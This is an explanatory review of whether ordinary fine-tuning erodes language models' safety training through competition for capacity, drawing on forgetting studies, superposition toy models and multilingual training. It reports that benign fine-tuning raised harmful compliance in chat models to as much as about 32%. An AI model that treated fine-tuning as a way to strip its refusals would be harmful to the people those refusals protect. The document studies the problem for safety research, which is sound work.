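# Competition for capacity inside AI models and the durability of safety training

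## Background: safety training, forgetting and three meanings of capacity

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly everything it does depends on a single set of numbers, usually billions of them, called weights or parameters. The same weights let it conjugate French verbs and refuse to help with a robbery, so training that improves one behaviour can damage another. Researchers have worried most about damage to the refusal of harmful requests, because refusal often weakens when someone trains a finished model further, even on ordinary data. A natural guess is that the model has run out of capacity and loses safety behaviour first, but this guess combines several claims, and "capacity" has at least three meanings.

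### How a model comes to refuse

Training begins with random weights. In the first stage, pretraining, developers use gradient descent to teach the network to predict each next token in trillions of tokens of text. A loss function measures how bad the network's predictions are on a small batch of text. The gradient of that loss shows how a slight change to each weight would raise or lower the loss. The training program then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with the next batch.

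A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering questions, so developers use further gradient descent to train it on requests paired with good answers. This is called instruction tuning. Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful output. It can use the same format, with refusals as the answers, or it can use people's preferences between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces answers and receives a reward that reflects those preferences. Direct preference optimisation trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a reward. Developers often combine instruction tuning and safety training, so the two are hard to separate in practice.

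In the last stage, whoever uses the model can fine-tune it. Fine-tuning is any further training of an already trained model, typically on a small dataset for a particular job. Many companies sell it as a service, in which the customer uploads examples and gets back a customised model. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a sequence of two tasks. The provider first trains the base model on a safety dataset, and the model is then trained on the customer's data. Ordinary fine-tuning lowers only the loss on the customer's data. That loss does not measure refusals, so nothing makes gradient descent correct a step that happens to weaken them.

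Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains far fewer weights. It freezes an original weight matrix W₀, which has d rows and k columns, and trains a small addition BA, so that the model computes with W₀ + BA. B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the developer sets the rank r to a small number. In GPT-3, an OpenAI model whose layers are 12,288 numbers wide, a square weight matrix holds about 151 million weights, while A and B at rank 4 together hold 98,304. Because the original weights don't change, removing BA restores the original model exactly. But while BA is in place, the model uses the sum for every input, so LoRA fine-tuning can also disturb old behaviour.

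### Refusal and harmful compliance

When asked how to rob a bank, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, refuses by answering that it can't fulfil the request. To measure how reliably a model refuses, researchers send it a few hundred harmful requests and have a second language model, the judge, label the answers. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses four labels: refusal, deflection (a lecture or a safe alternative in place of the requested help), compliance, and incoherent text. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests that the model carries out.

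Other researchers use different measures. Some check whether the model refused, others whether its answer contains anything harmful. An answer can be neither a refusal nor harmful, such as one that explains the risks of a plan without helping with it. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, scored the same fine-tuned models both ways and found that the two measures disagreed. Conclusions about the effects of fine-tuning also changed with the set of test questions. A percentage for "safety lost" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test and judge produced it.

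### Interference and catastrophic forgetting

Interference occurs when a change that improves one behaviour makes another worse, because both depend on the same weights or on the same directions in the network's internal activity. Let g₁ be the gradient of the loss on new data and g₂ the gradient of the loss on an old behaviour. A small step of size η against g₁ changes the old loss by roughly −η(g₁ · g₂). If the dot product is positive, the step helps both. If it is zero, the old behaviour is roughly unchanged, and if it is negative, learning the new material harms the old behaviour.

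Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier learned performance when a network trains on something new. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reviews the classic demonstration, in which McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network to add in 1989. The network first learned the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1, until it got them all right. It then trained only on the 17 sums that involve a two. Within one to five rounds of the new sums, its score on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was at 1%, and after 15 rounds the network got none of the old sums right. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference, though "catastrophic forgetting" is the more common name today. "Catastrophic" marked a contrast with people, who in comparable memory experiments forget old word pairs gradually as they learn new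 ones.

French attributes the problem to the single set of shared weights, which is also what lets such networks generalise. Imagine all possible settings of the weights as a landscape. Learning the ones takes the network to a point that works for the ones. Learning the twos then moves it to a point that works for the twos, and nothing in this second round of training keeps it near the first point.

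The small network may have had room for both sets of sums, since follow-up work suggests that a lack of space seldom caused this kind of forgetting. In a related word-pair experiment, McCloskey and Cohen changed the number of hidden units (the network's internal nodes), but this did little to reduce forgetting. The same kind of network easily learned both lists when they trained it on both at once. McClelland describes the general remedy, interleaved learning, which mixes new items with repeated old ones. So a network can have room for two things and still lose one of them because of the order in which it learned them.

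Failure on a test can also make the loss look larger than it is. Hetherington and Seidenberg found that a network often relearned material it seemed to have forgotten very quickly, although French notes that later work found cases of deeper forgetting. A model that has stopped refusing may likewise have kept much of what refusal requires.

### The 2023 finding

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) brought this old problem into AI safety with an experiment in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two safety-trained chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions and answers. They also trained the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct, a dataset of conversations about images. These datasets are meant to make a model useful, and a customer might choose one without worrying about safety.

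The training was also ordinary. It made one pass through the data, used the officially recommended settings for Llama and updated all the weights. Qi and colleagues gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after training, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The figures below give the share of answers with a score of 5, the most harmful, which is a strict measure of harmful compliance.

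| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Each model's starting points differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. Qi and colleagues used the same prompt before and after each fine-tune, so the prompt cannot explain the rise.

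This forgetting is mild compared with the addition network's. Even the worst case left about two-thirds of the answers below the top score. The damage was also uneven. In both models and with every dataset, requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got through more often than others. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made things worse, but extra passes through the data did not reliably do so. That last result fits poorly with the idea that new material steadily fills up a fixed store, though Qi and colleagues suspect it arises because an overtrained model also gets worse at answering harmful requests.

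Qi and colleagues offered two possible explanations for the loss of safety, catastrophic forgetting of the safety training and a built-in tension between being helpful and being harmless, but did not test one against the other. Alssum and colleagues later attributed the loss outright to forgetting. Cao and colleagues found that the effect persists in models newer than those of 2023, with refusal clearly weakened in 84 of 138 benign fine-tunes.

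### What "capacity" can mean

Capacity is whatever a model has a limited amount of, and researchers have measured quite different things under that name.

One meaning of capacity is the amount of information a model can store. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures this in bits. The information that a trained model holds about a dataset X is mem = H(X) − H(X | model), where H(X) is the number of bits needed to describe the data from scratch and H(X | model) is the number still needed by someone who has the model. Capacity is the largest value of mem over all possible datasets. To find it, Morris and colleagues trained small models on random strings of tokens. The information content of these strings is known exactly, and because they contain no patterns, a model can only predict them by memorising them. As the datasets grew, the number of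 memorised bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters, for example, memorised at most about 25 million bits, or some 3 megabytes.

The figure varies between studies. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used made-up facts instead of random strings and found 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than they estimate English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two results as a range of 2 to 4 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) puts the figure at about 0.8 for another family of small networks that had to memorise random labels.

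A million tokens of ordinary text carry very roughly a million bits, so a fine-tuning dataset of that size would easily fit in a model with a capacity of 14 billion bits, provided the model had free space. Morris and colleagues point to a model with 8 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that model could memorise less than 4 gigabytes. In their experiments on real text, models memorised until they were full and then traded memorised detail for general patterns. A pretrained model may well be full in this sense before safety training starts.

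Capacity can also mean the number of directions a model has available for representing features, which are patterns or concepts. As the model processes a token, each layer passes on a list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers usually model a feature as one direction in that space. On a flat sheet of paper, two arrows can be at right angles, so that moving along one doesn't change the position along the other, but a third arrow must lean towards or away from at least one of them. GPT-3's layers have space for 12,288 directions at right angles, and a network that needs more features than it has dimensions must let some overlap, which is called superposition. This limit is separate from storage, since doubling the number of layers would roughly double the parameters without adding any dimensions.

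The third meaning of capacity is the number of parameters that can change while the model learns something new. *LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines, 2025) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA additions of ranks from 1 to 512. The low-rank additions kept pace at first, then fell behind because they "run out of capacity", and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. It seldom mattered with the amounts of data typical of fine-tuning. In one run of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the rewards supplied at most about 320,000 bits of information, while a rank-1 addition to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million parameters. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) brought a model of similar size to 91% on a standard set of school mathematics problems by training only 13 parameters.

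Qi and colleagues let every weight in Llama-2 change during training, so a shortage of trainable parameters cannot explain their results for that model. Under a stricter definition, a parameter is free only if it can change without harming what the model already does. Few of the 7 billion weights may have been free in that sense, even though all were trainable.

### Three claims to test

The guess that safety goes first because room runs out contains three claims, and each could be true without the next.

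The most modest claim is that behaviours compete. It would gain support if a model trained on two behaviours did worse at each than models of the same size trained on only one, or if later training on one behaviour made the other worse. It would lose support if joint training did not reduce performance, or if related skills mostly helped each other. The addition experiment settles the question for one very small network, but how common and severe competition is in large networks remains open.

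A rise in harmful compliance after fine-tuning does not establish that safety loses more than other behaviours do, since the others may have declined as much. Testing that claim requires tracking refusals and other abilities through the same fine-tune, and the result depends on which abilities are compared. Arithmetic draws on the whole of pretraining, while refusal is learned late and from far less data. Another late-learned habit, such as a required answer format, would be a fairer comparison. If that habit fades as fast as refusal, then refusal is fragile because it was learned recently, not because it concerns safety. Scoring errors can also exaggerate the loss of safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions, and some of the models then replied to harmful requests with a single letter. An automated safety classifier marked many of those replies unsafe,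 so a breakdown of ordinary ability was recorded as a loss of safety.

The strongest claim is that fine-tuning erodes safety training because the model is short of capacity. If so, a model with more of whichever kind of capacity is scarce should keep more of its refusals under the same fine-tuning, and a compressed model should keep fewer. Comparisons between models on the market are weak evidence because larger models usually also differ in their data and safety training. Evidence against the claim would include a model that holds both its refusals and the new behaviour without growing once the training data interleave them, or one whose refusals return after a brief reminder. Neither result would fully rule out a role for capacity, since a network with little to spare may be easier to damage even if it can hold both behaviours.

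## How a network fits many features into few dimensions

A layer with fewer dimensions than features can leave some features out or hold them in superposition. Either way, the features compete for capacity. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the modern idea of superposition to early studies of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) then showed superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough that they could inspect every direction.

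### The toy model

The toy model's input is a list of n invented features, x₁ to xₙ. Each feature is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. High sparsity imitates real text, in which any particular subject is absent most of the time.

The network has to squeeze the n numbers through a layer with only m dimensions. Training assigns each feature i an arrow φᵢ in that smaller space, and the layer's activation is the sum of the arrows, each scaled by its feature's value:

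h = x₁φ₁ + x₂φ₂ + … + xₙφₙ

A readout is the later computation that extracts a feature from the activations and acts on it. Here the readout only has to reconstruct the original number. It takes the dot product φᵢ · h, adds a constant bᵢ, and replaces any negative result with zero, an operation called a ReLU. Before the ReLU, the result is

xᵢ(φᵢ · φᵢ) + Σ xⱼ(φᵢ · φⱼ) + bᵢ

where the sum runs over every other feature j. The first term is the signal. The sum is interference, and it vanishes if φᵢ is at right angles to the arrows of all the other features present.

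The loss is the sum of the features' squared reconstruction errors, each multiplied by an importance Iᵢ. Importance represents how much a feature helps with the network's task.

Elhage and colleagues trained this network on five features of differing importance with m = 2. When the features were almost always present, the network gave each of the two most important ones its own dimension and did not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity it represented four features as two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90% it represented all five as a pentagon.

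A smaller case shows why sparsity matters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, considers two features and one dimension. Each feature is either on or off, and is on with probability p. If the first feature takes the whole dimension, the network misses the second whenever it is on, so the average squared error is p. If the two share the dimension by pointing in opposite directions, the readout is right except when both are on and cancel out. That happens with probability p² and the network then misses both features, so the error is 2p². Sharing therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. With each feature on 1% of the time, it cuts the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

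The ReLU is essential to this. When two features have opposite arrows, the presence of one pushes the readout of the other below zero, and the ReLU sets that readout to zero. A negative constant bᵢ can also remove small positive interference, though it shrinks the true signal too. When Elhage and colleagues removed the ReLU, the network never used superposition and kept only the m most important features.

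Which features a network drops depends on their importance. In another experiment with two features and one dimension, Elhage and colleagues varied the second feature's importance from a tenth of the first's to ten times as much. The network dropped the second feature when it was unimportant and gave it the whole dimension when it was very important. If the features were sparse and of similar importance, they shared the dimension. The switches between these outcomes were abrupt.

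The arrangement also depends on which features occur together. The toy networks tended to put features that appear in the same inputs at right angles to each other. They tended to give opposite directions to features that never appear together, because such features can share a dimension with almost no interference.

### Measuring a feature's share

Allocated capacity is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how much of a dimension a feature has to itself:

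Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²

The sum in the denominator covers all features, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has Cᵢ = 1, and a feature with no arrow has Cᵢ = 0. Elhage and colleagues introduced an equivalent formula and called the result "dimensionality". *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) calls this quantity capacity and proves that the total over all features cannot exceed the number of dimensions.

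Take three arrows of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. Each arrow's dot product with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −1/2. So for each feature

C = 1² / (1² + (−1/2)² + (−1/2)²) = 1 / (3/2) = 2/3

The three shares add up to 2, the plane's total capacity. Two opposite arrows on a line get 1/2 each, and the five arrows of a regular pentagon get 2/5 each. Once the total is used up, one feature can gain capacity only if others lose some.

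A feature with a share of 2/3 can still be recovered in full. If only the first of the three features is present, at strength 1, the dot products are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, a perfect reconstruction. If the first two are both present at strength 1, each is reconstructed as 1/2. If all three are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, so no readout could distinguish this case from one where no feature is present. The error from sharing therefore depends on how often features coincide, which the formula leaves out. Shi and colleagues stress that Cᵢ describes only geometry, not how accurately a network recovers a feature or whether the network uses it.

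### Capacity goes where it lowers the loss most

Scherlis and colleagues treat capacity as a fixed budget to be divided among features. If all of it is in use and moving a little from one feature to another would lower the loss, the allocation isn't optimal. At the optimum, extra capacity must therefore lower the loss at the same rate, λ, for every feature that has a partial share. A feature gets a full dimension if extra capacity would still lower the loss at a rate of at least λ when its share reaches 1. It gets nothing if even the first bit of capacity would lower the loss at a rate of λ or less.

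This result assumes only that extra capacity never makes the loss worse and that every allocation within the budget corresponds to some arrangement of arrows. Spreading capacity across features is then best if each addition helps less than the one before, while giving each feature full capacity or none is best if each addition helps more. In the toy models, sparse features have diminishing returns and dense features have increasing ones.

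To get exact thresholds, Scherlis and colleagues analysed a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features, where the weights represent importance. The table applies their formulas to six features in three dimensions and shows what happens to the sixth feature when the other five have importance 1.

| How often each feature is present | The network drops the sixth if its importance is below | The sixth gets its own dimension if its importance is above |
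|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 1.82 |
| 5% | 0.09 | 2.30 |

At 60%, the sixth feature gets either a whole dimension or none. As all the features become sparser, it shares a dimension over a range of relative importance that widens in both directions, and it keeps a small share even when it is only a tenth as important as the others.

### What this predicts for a rarely needed behaviour

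All the features in the table are equally rare. A behaviour that is rarely needed in training is a different case, because its features are rarer than the rest.

Call such a feature r and let it be present with probability pᵣ. To keep the algebra short, assume that features are either fully present or absent, that two are hardly ever present at once, and that the constants bᵢ are zero. Write [z]₊ for z with negative values replaced by zero. The parts of the toy model's loss that involve r are then

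pᵣIᵣ(1 − |φᵣ|²)² + pᵣ Σⱼ Iⱼ[φⱼ · φᵣ]₊² + Iᵣ Σⱼ pⱼ[φᵣ · φⱼ]₊²

The first part is the loss from missing r when it is present. The second is the loss from r interfering with other features. The third is the loss from false alarms, when another feature makes r seem present. As pᵣ falls, the first two parts shrink, but the third doesn't, because it depends on how common the other features are. In a crowded space, nearly every direction overlaps with another feature's direction, so below some frequency of r, the loss is lowest when φᵣ is zero.

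Elhage and colleagues started with five equally important features, each present 5% of the time and represented by arrows in a plane, arranged as a pentagon. When they made one feature rarer, the other four arrows moved closer to its arrow. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, at roughly 2%, the best solution left it out and arranged the other four as two opposite pairs. When they made it more common instead, the other arrows moved away from it.

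High importance can make up for rarity. If r and another feature j are competing for one whole dimension, r should get the dimension when pᵣIᵣ is greater than pⱼIⱼ. So if r is a hundred times rarer than j, it has to be more than a hundred times as important when it occurs.

If harmful requests are a tiny part of a language model's training data, features used only to refuse them should therefore get a small share of a dimension or none, unless the loss heavily penalizes mistakes on those requests. None of these toy experiments tests this prediction.

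The prediction is tentative. Refusal may rely on features that are useful elsewhere. Recognising violence, for example, also helps a model predict news reports and novels, so the relevant frequency is that of all these uses combined. The toy model also learns everything at once from one fixed mixture, whereas developers usually add safety training at a late stage, in which harmful requests are common. Finally, the prediction concerns what a model learns initially. A small share would make refusal easier to lose afterwards only if later training shifts the overlapping directions, which the toy model doesn't address.

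*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studied the same toy model with large numbers of features and found that the layer has a critical width. Below that width, only some of the features have arrows of appreciable length and the rest vanish. Once the layer is wider, every feature has an appreciable arrow and the loss falls in inverse proportion to the width. So in a wide enough network, the features of a rare behaviour would remain but would be subject to interference.

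### Storing features and computing with them

A layer that only has to hold features can hold far more of them than it has dimensions if they overlap slightly, because the number of directions nearly at right angles to one another can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Reading the features back is harder, and the difficulty depends mainly on how many are present at the same time. Shi and colleagues report that the layer's width must grow almost as fast as k² for one fixed linear readout to recover every combination of k features. A more elaborate procedure, which searches for the sparsest explanation of the activation, needs a width that grows only about in proportion to k.

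How well a network appears to preserve a feature can depend on the readout. When two features share one line, a ReLU readout is nearly perfect if the features are rare, while the best linear readout never explains more than half of either feature's variation. A researcher who tested only a linear readout could wrongly conclude that the network had mostly lost a feature.

A network also has to compute new features from old ones. A model that refuses to help build weapons, for instance, might combine "asks for instructions" with "concerns weapons". Elhage and colleagues tested a simple computation, the absolute value of each feature. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons would handle 20 features. When they gave a network 40 neurons and 100 very sparse features, it learned to use each neuron for several features and computed useful approximations of the absolute values.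 So networks can compute in superposition, at least on this task.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) derives a limit on how many features a network of a given size can compute. In one task, the network computes N logical ANDs, each of which is true only when two particular input features are both present. The same architecture must be able to compute any such list of ANDs, in any order, given suitable weights. The N outputs can be ordered in N! ways, so the weights must hold about N log₂ N bits to specify one order. A network with n neurons per layer, a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight holds on the order of n² bits, so N can be at most on the order of n²/log n. The bound still holds, up to a constant factor, if the network makes mistakes on a limited share of inputs.

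The gap between storing and computing is therefore exponential. For a layer as wide as GPT-3's, with 12,288 dimensions, n²/log₂ n is about 11 million, but the bound ignores constant factors, so this figure gives only a sense of scale. Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to the limit, computing N ANDs without error using on the order of √N log N neurons, as long as only a few input features are present at once.

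The bound links two meanings of capacity, because a network can run out of room for information in its weights while it still has directions to spare. Adler and Shavit conclude that the bound limits how far anyone can compress a model without losing some of the functions it could compute. Shi and colleagues are more cautious, because the bound applies to a design that must handle every list in the family, and a network built for one particular list may need much less. Applying the bound to a real compressed model would require showing that the model's work resembles the task in the proof.

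It is less clear whether ordinary training finds such efficient solutions, and Shi and colleagues recount a dispute about it. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. It beat a baseline that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, and they took this as evidence of computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the setup had mixed an extra linear component into the target, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained on the target without that component. With the usual squared error, the network handled half the features and ignored the rest. When they raised the error to the fourth power, which penalizes large errors much more, the network spread its neurons over all 100 features and approximated each one. The loss function, as well as the number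 of neurons, can therefore affect whether a network ignores some features or approximates all of them.

### How much carries over to language models

The basic toy results are solid, since researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced parts of them. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks but were much less sure that the tidy geometric shapes would. Scherlis and colleagues' network, for example, forms one large overlapping group instead of the original toy model's pairs and pentagons.

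The evidence for superposition in trained language models is indirect. Many neurons in these models respond to several unrelated things, which superposition would explain. But Shi and colleagues point out that such neurons also form by chance, from the random starting weights, in networks with room for every feature, and nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. Some concepts also don't fit the idea that each feature has a single direction. Days of the week and months of the year, for instance, can lie on a circle in a two-dimensional plane.

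Counting features directly has proved difficult. Adler and Shavit cite researchers who extracted about 12 million interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and thought the true number was probably far higher. Shi and colleagues treat such counts as a product of the method, because researchers choose in advance how many candidate features to look for. Plausible labels are also weak evidence that the features are real. Shi and colleagues describe an earlier study in which observers found a coherent pattern in 82% of randomly chosen directions and 80% of real neurons. In their review, no one had shown, with a stated list of features and a stated readout, that a layer of a trained network held more recoverable features than it had dimensions.

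It is also unknown whether features share dimensions less as models get wider. Liu and colleagues, whose work the review covers, found that the loss of openly available language models is inversely proportional to width raised to the power 0.91. This is close to the simple inverse proportion that the toy model predicts when every feature has an arrow. If that explanation is right, these models are wide enough to keep rare features, but the overlap still raises their loss. The match concerns only the final step, in which the model turns activations into words, and other mechanisms could produce the same curve. Gurnee and colleagues, also in the review, switched off a single neuron that detects French text, which raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The larger model evidently depended less on that neuron, but the experiment doesn't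 show whether its features overlapped any less.

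## Competition between languages and tasks that are trained together

Training on several languages is a clean way to test whether behaviours compete in real networks. Researchers can train one network on Telugu alone and another of the same design on Telugu and English, then compare their performance in Telugu. Several groups have made such comparisons, using between two and 400 languages. They found that languages do compete, but the loss in performance is usually small in large networks, and some of the apparent shortage of capacity was actually a shortage of data.

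### The curse of multilinguality

The phrase "curse of multilinguality" comes from *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019). The researchers, at Facebook AI, trained networks of a fixed size to predict hidden tokens in text covering 7 to 100 languages, then tested them on XNLI. In this benchmark, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The model learns the task from English examples and must apply it in other languages.

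Going from 7 languages to 15 improved the results, especially for languages with little text, such as Swahili and Urdu. Researchers call this positive transfer, meaning that what a network learns from one language also helps with another. Beyond 15 languages, accuracy fell in all languages. Overall accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100. Conneau and colleagues attributed the decline to dilution of the network's capacity, by which they meant its number of parameters. When more languages share the same network, there are fewer parameters for each.

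If dilution is the cause, a bigger network should handle more languages, and the results supported this up to a point. When Conneau and colleagues went from 7 languages to 30, they also widened the layers from 768 numbers to 960, and the two networks performed equally well. A network with 100 languages and layers 1,152 numbers wide still performed worse. They attributed this to its vocabulary, the list of tokens it can read. Every network had the same 150,000 tokens, so adding languages left fewer tokens for each one. In a separate test with 100 languages, they enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 tokens to 256,000 and narrowed the network to keep the total number of parameters the same. Average accuracy rose by 2.8%, so the placement of the parameters mattered as well as their number.

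When training drew more of its batches from languages with a lot of text, performance improved in English and French but fell in Swahili and Urdu. This resembles the toy models, where capacity goes to the features that lower the loss most. But training on more English batches would improve English even in a network with spare capacity.

### Interference between two languages

Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov (2020), in *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models*, studied interference between only two languages at a time. For each of Arabic, French, Russian, Hindi, Swahili and Telugu, they trained one network on that language alone and another of the same design on that language and English. They then fine-tuned and tested both networks in that language on finding names in a text, labelling parts of speech, and answering questions about a passage. The table gives average scores out of 100 over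 the languages that had test data.

| Task | Trained alone | Trained with English | Trained with English, some layers separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 86.9 | 84.7 | 86.5 |
| Parts of speech | 91.4 | 88.4 | 90.5 |
| Answering questions | 62.0 | 58.6 | 60.9 |

Sharing a network with English lowered scores by between two and three and a half points. Earlier work had mostly reported such losses for languages with a lot of text, but Telugu, with only 300,000 sentences, fell furthest on name-finding, from 82.1 to 76.2. Only Swahili improved, from 85.1 to 86.1.

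Swahili had the smallest corpus, and the network trained on it alone began to overfit, improving on its training text while getting worse on new text. To check whether scarce data explained the exception, Wang and colleagues cut French and Russian down to 100,000 sentences each. French scored 88.0 alone and 86.5 with English when trained on its full corpus, but 81.7 alone and 83.2 with English when trained on the smaller one. Adding a second language can therefore help when data is very scarce, even though it can hurt otherwise.

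The amount of French or Russian text in training made little difference to performance in English. If languages competed mainly for storage, a larger French corpus should have taken up more room and hurt English more. The choice of language did matter, since English did worse alongside Russian than alongside French, which is closer to English. Adding a third, related language didn't help Hindi or Telugu, which scored about the same without one.

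Wang and colleagues also looked for the conflict inside the networks. Every ten training steps, they computed the gradient for a batch in each language and found cases where the two gradients pointed in opposing directions. They also froze the trained weights, searched for the subset that each language needed, and found that some parameters mattered to only one language.

The last column of the table gives results for a network in which each language had its own feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, while the rest of the network was shared. Separating these layers removed most of the loss but also nearly all the transfer between languages. The sharing that causes interference also lets a skill learned in one language work in another. After learning name-finding in English, a fully shared network scored 57.4 on average in the other languages, compared with 13.8 for one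 with separate layers.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of capacity. Every network trained for the same number of steps, and the bilingual ones spent some of those steps on English. They therefore had less practice in the other language, which could explain some of the gap. The separate layers also added parameters.

### Lack of data or lack of capacity

In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters to test four common assumptions about multilingual training.

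| Assumption | Model size | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| More English makes other languages worse | 1.1 and 3 billion | True only when English replaces text in those languages |
| A major language from the same family helps most | 1.1 billion | Not consistently; English did as well as Russian for Slavic languages until it made up more than half of the data |
| Adding languages in stages reduces interference | 3 billion | False; non-English languages reached about the same final loss |
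| More languages make each one worse | 3 billion | False for the natural mix of languages; partly true when rare languages got extra weight |

Foroutan and colleagues tested the first assumption in 30 languages, using two token budgets to separate the effect of less data from the effect of limited capacity. In the first, they fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, so adding English meant removing text in other languages. Performance in those languages held steady until English reached about 40% of the mix and declined from about 50%. In the second, they kept 90 billion tokens of non-English text and added up to 135 billion tokens of English, or 60% of the total. Performance in the other languages hardly changed. Since a network of the same size could learn from the added English with almost no harm to the other languages, the decline under the fixed total must have come mainly from the loss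 of non-English text.

The test of staged training is also relevant to forgetting. For the first quarter of the run, some of the models trained on English alone, or on English and three other major languages, before the rest were added. Each time new languages were added, the loss on the earlier ones rose for a while and then recovered, because the earlier languages were still in the mix. English ended up slightly better when it came first, but only because those runs contained more English.

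To test the last assumption, the researchers kept English at 40 billion of 100 billion tokens and increased the number of languages from 25 to 400. With languages in their natural proportions, the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When rare languages were given extra weight, the English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707, and the loss on the other languages rose by up to about 0.1. The rise on the other languages was smaller when the earlier languages kept all their tokens, so part of it came from having less data in those languages.

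This is a mild test of competition because the added languages were always rarer than those already in the mix, so in natural proportions they took up few tokens and needed little of the network's capacity. Foroutan and colleagues conclude that what remains of the curse reflects the finite capacity of models and the poor quality of text in rare languages. But they didn't vary model size in this experiment, so it can't show how much capacity contributes. An unchanged loss is also ambiguous, because English may have helped the other languages about as much as it hurt them by competing for capacity.

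### How much larger the model must be

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and its data. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, fitted one that has separate terms for crowding and for help between languages. It draws on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters and mixtures of up to 50 languages, with equal amounts of training on each language:

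L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β

L is the loss on one language, K the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens in that language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the other letters are fitted constants. The middle term is the loss due to limited model size. If φ is positive, this term grows as languages are added. The last term is the loss due to limited data. If ψ is negative, each language needs less text of its own when the model trains on more languages.

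The fit gave φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04, so both effects exist but are weak. If a developer goes from 10 languages to 40 without changing the model or the amount of text per language, the size term grows by about 16% (4^0.11 ≈ 1.16) and the data term shrinks by about 5% (4^−0.04 ≈ 0.95).

The developer needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total tokens to bring both terms back to their old values. If the original model had 1 billion parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens in each of its 10 languages, the new one needs 1.4 billion parameters and about 6.9 billion tokens in each of its 40 languages. Each language gets 32% less text, but the total rises from 100 billion tokens to 274 billion. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so it rises by a factor of about 3.8.

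Under the fitted law, a network needs only 1.4 times the parameters for four times the languages. If the languages shared nothing, each would need its own portion of the network and the parameters would have to quadruple, so most of what a network learns about one language also serves others. Some competition remains, and Longpre and colleagues found that a larger model relieves it more effectively than additional data.

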